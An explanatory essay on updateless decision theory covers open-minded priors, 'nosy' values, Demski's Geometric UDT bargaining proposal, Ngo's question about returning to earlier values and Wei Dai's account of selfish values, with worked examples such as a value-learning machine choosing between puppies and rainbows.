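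One reader of *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* was comfortable paying Omega forever and thought the difficulties had more to do with philosophy than learning. Demski agreed that the two were closely related and that his opening example would mainly persuade people who already half-agreed with him.

### Revising the prior itself

An agent sometimes discovers a possibility that its prior left out because it had never thought of it. *Open-minded updatelessness* (Macé, Clifton and Kollin, 2023) proposes that the agent then work out what its prior should have been if it had thought of everything it can think of now. Among the policies that fit what it has already done, it switches to the one that is best by this revised prior. The LessWrong reference entry *Open-Minded Updatelessness* (last edited May 2026) describes the general idea as changing some probabilities without fully updating on the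 evidence.

The 2023 post uses a game of chicken between a driver and a predictor. Each can dare or swerve. The driver gets −10 if both dare, −1 if she swerves after the predictor dares, and 0 if she dares after it swerves. The predictor moves first, but it foresees her policy and swerves if she would dare no matter what it did. She therefore plans to always dare. The predictor dares anyway. She hadn't considered until then that some predictors are crazy and always dare.

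If she were closed-minded, she would ignore this idea and stick to her plan. If she updated, she would compare −10 with −1 and swerve. An open-minded driver asks what probability p she should have given to crazy predictors at the start. Always daring is worth −10p, and swerving whenever the predictor dares is worth −1, so she swerves only if p is above 0.1. If p is 0.05, she dares and crashes, because always daring has the higher expected value under that prior.

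If p is 0.2, swerving is the better policy, worth −1 instead of −2. But a sane predictor can exploit this by daring on purpose, so that the driver thinks of crazy predictors and swerves. She gets −1 against this predictor, while a closed-minded driver would get 0. Macé and colleagues show that no rule can always be both best by the revised prior and safe from this kind of exploitation. They prefer a rule that is best by the revised prior, which means giving up some of the protection that made updatelessness attractive.

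The proposal also needs a method for revising the prior. One suggestion, reverse Bayesianism, is to keep the ratios between the probabilities of old possibilities. Someone who gave rain 0.3 and dry weather 0.7, and who now thinks of snow and gives it 0.1, would lower the others to 0.27 and 0.63. *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness* (2021) examines whether the Bayesian rule of leaving unaffected beliefs alone extends to such cases. According to Macé and colleagues, critics of reverse Bayesianism argue that the new possibility may be relevant to how likely the old ones are. For example, thinking of snow may remind you that it is winter, when rain is more likely.

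A poor method can also interfere with learning. Sterkenburg and de Heide found that an earlier proposal for adding statistical hypotheses while data are coming in loses the usual Bayesian guarantee that the learner's opinions will merge with the true hypothesis. They designed another method that keeps a version of the guarantee.

In a comment on *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT*, one of the original proposal's authors gives further reflection on how to set priors as a second reason to revise one. This makes it hard to separate revising the prior from updating. The driver isn't supposed to raise p just because this predictor dared. But she may set p by thinking about how predictors evolve, and much of what she knows about evolution comes from observation.

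Demski defends some updating about the prior. He imagines people who want an AI to use their prior but have narrowed it down to two candidates, one of which would lead to catastrophe. They would want the AI to find out which candidate is right and then use it, instead of forever choosing policies by an even mixture of the two. He concludes that some kinds of uncertainty call for updating, but he isn't sure how to identify them.

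### A posterior as a compressed policy

Ordinary updating can be seen as a practical way to store and carry out a policy. In the first version of the mugging with a biased coin, a table listing a response to every sequence of ten tosses has 1,024 entries, and one for thirty tosses has more than a billion. An agent that counts heads needs to distinguish only 11 cases for ten tosses, or 31 for thirty. It can turn the count into a probability and pay if the probability of heads is below 10/11. On this reading, a posterior is a compressed policy, and the agent has to work out a response only to the history that occurs.

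According to Demski and colleagues, this works if payoffs are at least approximately local and observations approximately fixed, as in the umbrella problem. They write that "UDT behaves updatefully unless it thinks it has a good reason not to."

But an agent that stores only its posterior can't recognise the exceptions. To do so, it would also have to keep its earlier probabilities and check whether anything in the world responds to its policy. Eventual Learning offers a compromise, in which the agent keeps its earlier probabilities for a while and then discards them.

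The reading also assumes a complete policy to compress. The ten coin tosses have one, but the driver's original prior didn't include crazy predictors, and a logical inductor's first prices don't determine a sensible response to later proofs. In Demski's 2024 post, an imagined critic suggests that limited agents update only because comparing every policy would take too much computation. Demski worries that this leaves UDT as the ideal for such agents to approximate. Kosoy likewise allowed that a past self may trust a successor that has run computations the past self couldn't. In these cases, updating does more than carry out an earlier plan with less computation, because the agent couldn't have made the plan without first learning something.

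## An agent that is unsure of its own values

An agent may also have to learn what it values. Podgorski, in *Normative Uncertainty and the Dependence Problem*, describes a gourmet who must choose between chicken and falafel without knowing whether animals have moral status. This raises a difficulty for the claim that an agent needs only values, because such an agent chooses its policy by a ranking of combined outcomes, which it needs before it observes anything. If it still has to learn that ranking, it seems to have no basis for choosing. Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection*, describes an agent that updates its values as selecting its future values, and it has to select them using its current ones.

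One can try to avoid the problem by treating the right values as a fact about the world. For example, eating meat is fine in some possible worlds and wrong in others. The agent's utility function scores each world by the values that are right in that world. The function never changes, so a UDT agent can use it to choose a policy such as "find out which values are right, then act on them".

### Values that extend to other worlds

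Abram Demski asked cousin_it about a difficulty with this approach that he had discussed with Alex Appel (Diffractor). Suppose an agent gives equal weight to two value systems, one opposed to eating meat and one in favour, and will learn which is right before it eats. If each system counts only the meat eaten in the world where that system is right, the best policy is to eat meat if the system in favour is right and abstain otherwise.

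But the vegetarian values may be "nosy", meaning that they also count what happens in worlds where other values are right. Suppose that eating in the meat-eaters' world is worth +1 by the meat-eating values and −2 by the vegetarian ones. Under the prior, a policy of eating there is worth

0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 2 = −0.5

so the best policy forbids it. An agent that updates would learn that the meat-eating values are right, drop the second term and eat.

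As in counterfactual mugging, the disagreement arises because payoffs aren't local. How good the vegetarians' world is by vegetarian standards depends on what the agent would have done in the other world. If both value systems are fully nosy, the agent maximises the same mixture of the two in every world, like the merged agent that maximises aU + bV, so finding out which values are right doesn't change what it does.

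In *Geometric UDT* (2025), Demski gives an example with larger stakes. The designers of a superintelligent machine know that humans value either puppies or rainbows, and consider the two equally likely. The machine can find out which within three seconds of starting. Filling a universe with rainbows is worth 100 if humans value rainbows, and filling it with puppies is worth 90 if they value puppies. The table gives each policy's expected utility, first if each value system counts only its own universe, then if each counts both equally.

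| Policy | Own universe only | Both universes |
|---|---|---|
| Always make puppies | 45 | 90 |
| Always make rainbows | 50 | 100 |
| Make what humans there value | 95 | 95 |
| Make what humans there don't value | 0 | 95 |

In the first case, which cousin_it had used to defend UDT, the machine learns what humans value and provides it. In the second case, the machine makes rainbows even when the evidence for puppies is overwhelming, and it is indifferent between giving people what they value and giving them the opposite.

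The values have to be very nosy for this to happen here. If each system counts the other universe at a fraction n of its own, always making rainbows is worth 50 + 50n, which exceeds 95 only when n is above 0.9. The threshold is lower if the right values are hard to satisfy. If a universe of puppies were worth only 30, it would be 0.3.

### Whether nosy values make sense

cousin_it found such values irrational and not worth modelling. He imagined someone thanking Zeus for revealing that cows have feelings, and concluding that eating cows would be wrong even if Zeus had revealed that they had none. The revelation was the person's only reason for objecting, so the objection shouldn't extend to a world where the opposite is true.

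Appel answered that this is less odd than it sounds. Someone looking into a mathematical universe where torture was considered good could reasonably hope that a stray cosmic ray would reverse the values of an agent there. Appel still thought that building a value learner whose prior contained preferences over all worlds would be a bad idea, because those preferences would place unwanted demands on its actions in our world.

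cousin_it then offered a version he did accept. Suppose a computer called HAL says that cows have feelings. One may now be fairly sure that eating them would be wrong even if HAL had malfunctioned and said the opposite. This is ordinary doubt about a source. One can model it with two worlds, one where eating cows is wrong and one where it isn't, and evidence that is sometimes misleading. It needs no preferences about other worlds.

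The two versions are closer than cousin_it's treatment suggests. Demski and Appel thought that nosiness might be self-limiting, because caring more about other worlds means caring less about one's own, much as raising one probability lowers another. Suppose each value system distributes a total weight of 1 across worlds, and the vegetarian values put half of theirs on the meat-eaters' world. If a meal matters equally to both systems, eating there is worth 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.25, so the agent eats.

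Now suppose the vegetarian values aren't nosy, but HAL always approves of eating meat when it is fine and approves half the time when it is wrong. The policy of eating whenever HAL approves has the same value, 0.25. A Bayesian who hears HAL approve would give the meat-eating values a probability of 2/3. With a fixed total, caring about other worlds therefore leads to the same choices as doubting one's evidence.

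This is somewhat reassuring to anyone worried about nosy values, but less so to someone who wants to do without probabilities. The limit depends on the weights adding up to 1 and on a common scale for the two value systems. Reaching −2 within the limit requires a meal to matter at least twice as much by the vegetarian values as by the meat-eating ones. cousin_it's theory leaves a and b open, so it gives no way to compare the two.

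Demski answers the charge of irrationality by arguing that nosy values are hard to exclude, whether or not they make sense. A utility function scores one world at a time, but it can still count puppies in another world if the world it scores contains good information about that other one. For example, someone in puppy-world may simulate rainbow-world in detail. If mathematical statements are true or false, mathematics also contains adequate descriptions of both worlds, and a utility function can depend on those. Anyone who cares about creatures in the Game of Life that nobody will ever simulate, as Garrabrant's speaker did, has nosy values in this sense.

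Removing nosy preferences from the prior wouldn't be enough either. In puppy-world, Omega might simulate what the machine would do in rainbow-world and create or destroy puppies accordingly. The machine's choice in rainbow-world would then affect utility even if the utility function counted only the puppies in puppy-world. Lizard World works the same way, with strange beliefs in place of strange values.

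Demski also thinks human values may be nosy, so giving nosy hypotheses a probability of zero could exclude the right one. He considered calling the other hypotheses "nice neighbors", but a reader pointed out that these neighbours don't mind if everyone around them is being tortured.

Another reader suggested changing the machine's goal. It would aim for each output to match the values it had inferred when it produced that output, rather than for the world to match whatever values it eventually infers. This makes payoffs local by design, so UDT would learn values just as an updating agent does. It also rules out in advance the possibility that humans care about other worlds.

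### A bargain between value systems

Demski's own proposal keeps nosy values in the prior but stops adding them up. Geometric UDT treats the hypotheses about values as parties to a negotiation. It starts from a fallback policy b, the one an updating agent would follow, and chooses the policy π with the greatest product

Π [E(u | H, π) − E(u | H, b)]

taken over all hypotheses H. Each factor is the amount by which π improves on the fallback if H is right. This is the bargaining solution proposed by the mathematician John Nash, with hypotheses in place of people.

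The formula needs one condition that Demski leaves out, which is that no hypothesis does worse than under the fallback. In the first version of the puppy problem, giving people the opposite of what they value would lose 100 in one world and 90 in the other. The product of −100 and −90 is 9,000, so without the condition the formula would choose this policy. A reader noticed the general problem and thought one could easily assume it away.

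With that condition, the agent with nosy vegetarian values eats meat in the meat-eaters' world. A ban there would gain 2 by the vegetarian values but lose 1 by the meat-eating values, with nothing to offset the loss. Now suppose the agent could also allow oysters in the vegetarians' world, which is worth +2 by nosy meat-eating values and −1 by vegetarian ones. Together, the two changes improve on the fallback by 1 under each system of values, so the agent makes both. It gives up meat even after learning that eating meat is right, in exchange for oysters in a world that isn't real. A system of values can therefore still affect what the agent does in a world where that system is wrong, but only if the loss by the other system is made up elsewhere.

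By the complete class theorem, a bargain that can't be improved for one hypothesis without making it worse for another also maximises expected utility under some prior. Demski calls this the "fair" prior and contrasts it with the "honest" prior, which describes what the designers believe. In the meat example without oysters, the honest prior gives each system 1/2, but eating is the best policy only if the meat-eating values have a weight of at least 2/3. One chooses the fair prior for the policy it leads to, so its weights don't measure how likely each system is to be right or how much anyone cares about it.

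A reader of *Geometric UDT* objected that nothing had gone wrong. The reader argued that if both value systems count being satisfied in one universe as equal to being satisfied in the other, the machine has no reason to find out which universe it is in, and should make rainbows because they take fewer resources. Demski said this depends on what "50% puppies, 50% rainbows" means. If it describes what people want, the machine should make rainbows. If it describes their uncertainty about what they really want, always making rainbows would be an avoidable disaster for people who turn out to love puppies.

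He added that geometric UDT is better by their true values, whatever those are. This is true compared with updating, which is the fallback, but not compared with always making rainbows. If people's true values are nosy and favour rainbows, always making them is worth 200, while the bargain yields only 100. Demski seemed to accept that the usual expected-utility case for learning assumes that values aren't nosy. Geometric UDT instead offers insurance, since it gives up a possible 200 to avoid a possible 0.

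The proposal fails if two hypotheses are exact opposites. Any gain for one is a loss for the other, so the only acceptable policies give both the same utility as the fallback. Their factors are then zero, which makes the whole product zero, and the agent has no reason to choose improvements that would benefit every other hypothesis. If the prior is so broad that every utility function in it has an exact opposite, which Demski expects to be common with machine learning, no improvement on the fallback exists. He suggests bargaining only within a coalition of hypotheses that very probably includes human values, but someone would have to choose the coalition.

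Geometric UDT therefore gives little support to the idea that updating is just a shortcut. To find its fallback, the agent must know what an updating agent would do, which requires the honest prior. The agent still chooses a complete policy before seeing any evidence, but it judges the policy against what each value system would have received from an updating agent. Demski has since suggested that the division into hypotheses determines how updateless an agent should be. If the agent is certain what it values, it follows ordinary UDT, because the bargain has only one party. If it treats every fact as bearing on what it should care about, it behaves like an updating agent.

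### Going back to earlier values

Richard Ngo has questioned whether an agent can return to an earlier state of belief and keep its present values. He was considering a version of UDT for limited agents. To decide, the agent returns to its beliefs at some earlier time, briefly looks for the policy that best serves its utility function, judged by those beliefs, and applies that policy to what it knows now. The earlier self has less information and less time to think, but somehow has the same utility function. Ngo asked how you are meant to know what you care about if you go back to before you knew who or where you were.

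The earlier self could choose a policy that covers every utility function it might later have. But it would then need to add up the utilities of what are in effect different agents, and there is no standard way to do that. Ngo next considered letting it choose a value-learning method along with the policy, and judging the pair by how well the policy served the values that the method produced. He withdrew this idea because it would favour methods that produce easily satisfied values. Finally, he suggested that the agent go back to its earlier preferences too, including those about how its values should develop, and use them to choose both the policy and the method.

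He thought this brought UDT closer to an ethical theory. People got their present values from somewhere, and Ngo asked whether being told by an earlier self to change what you value is any stranger than being told to change what you do.

A commenter replied that UDT needs no change. However an agent works out its values, it can treat the result as another observation and choose a policy that covers every possible result. The agent then maximises "value", and dogs or apples matter only as means to it. But the commenter thought real agents don't work like this, and warned that such an agent would be vulnerable to worlds in which it cares a great deal about something easy to produce.

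Ngo was willing to accept some of these bargains. Suppose that in one world lollipops are ten times as easy to make as paperclips, and in another the reverse. You want paperclips but find yourself in the lollipop world. A lollipop-maximiser tells you that, before learning which world it was in, it committed to giving paperclip-maximisers all its resources in the paperclip world, provided they would do the same for it in the lollipop world. If each of you can make ten of the easy item or one of the hard one, refusing gives you one paperclip here and ten there, an average of 5.5. Agreeing gives you none here and twenty there, an average of 10, so an agent following UDT would hand over its resources.

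But Ngo thought it would be nuts to accept the same deal from an agent that wants to create pain, and he pointed out that pain is easier to create than pleasure. The commenter answered that expected utility doesn't distinguish the two cases. An agent that believes in the relevant worlds will take every such deal, and an agent that adjusts its beliefs to avoid these deals has only moved the problem into its beliefs.

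Another commenter thought Ngo had misread the original purpose of UDT. The theory assumed an agent whose preferences never change, and returning to an earlier state was a way to preserve the preferences it had then. If the agent's current utility function differs from its earlier one, the current one is mistaken. This makes UDT consistent, but it protects only values the agent already had. The commenter acknowledged that an agent that doesn't know its own preferences is a further complication that early discussions usually left out.

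A different comment on LessWrong raises the question of why an updateless agent should have a utility function at all. Agents that act in many situations have a reason to make their choices consistent with one another, and this consistency allows their preferences to be described as expected utility. An agent that chooses a single policy, from total ignorance, has no other choices to be consistent with. If this is right, the values in UDT come from agents that update, and UDT can't explain why those values have the form they do.

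### Care centred on oneself

Selfishness is the most familiar example of this problem. In *Where do selfish values come from?*, Wei Dai notes that people seem to care more about themselves than about others, although nobody is born with a description of themselves in their brain. He lists three ways to design a selfish agent.

| Design | What the agent values | Pays in counterfactual mugging? |
|---|---|---|
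| 1 | Its own perceptions, such as pleasure | No |
| 2 | What happens to one individual, described in its utility function from the start | It can |
| 3 | Everyone at first, but after each observation, only those who have made the same observation | No |

The second design suits UDT but doesn't fit humans. Agents with either of the other two designs would want to change themselves. In an example from the discussion of Dai's post, an egoist is about to be copied, and one copy will then choose between one unit of pleasure for itself and two for the other copy. Before the copying, the egoist regards both copies as its future selves, so it wants the chooser to give the other copy two units. After the copying, a chooser with the first design takes the one unit for itself.

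One reader thought that a selfish agent could do without a full description of itself. A file's position on a disk is a short number, but it picks out the right data as long as it stays on the same computer. Similarly, a brain could refer to "the person this brain belongs to", which explains how selfishness could fit into a newborn's brain. But on another computer, the same number picks out different data. After copying, "this person" would refer to someone different in each copy, so the copies would again disagree about the two units.

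Dai then asks what someone with such values should do on noticing the problem. An artificial agent of the third kind would freeze its present values by turning itself into an agent of the second kind. But people also judge their way of deciding by standards other than its own. They might conclude that letting observations narrow their concern was a mistake, and rewind their values to before it happened. Someone who rewinds to before their first observation is no longer selfish, because at that point they cared about everyone. Dai also considers keeping the inconsistent decision theory, perhaps because people value having one that isn't too alien, and says he doesn't know what to conclude.

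Freezing an agent's values preserves selfishness, but observation has already shaped those values. Rewinding them to before all evidence removes that influence, but it also loses the values Dai wanted to explain.
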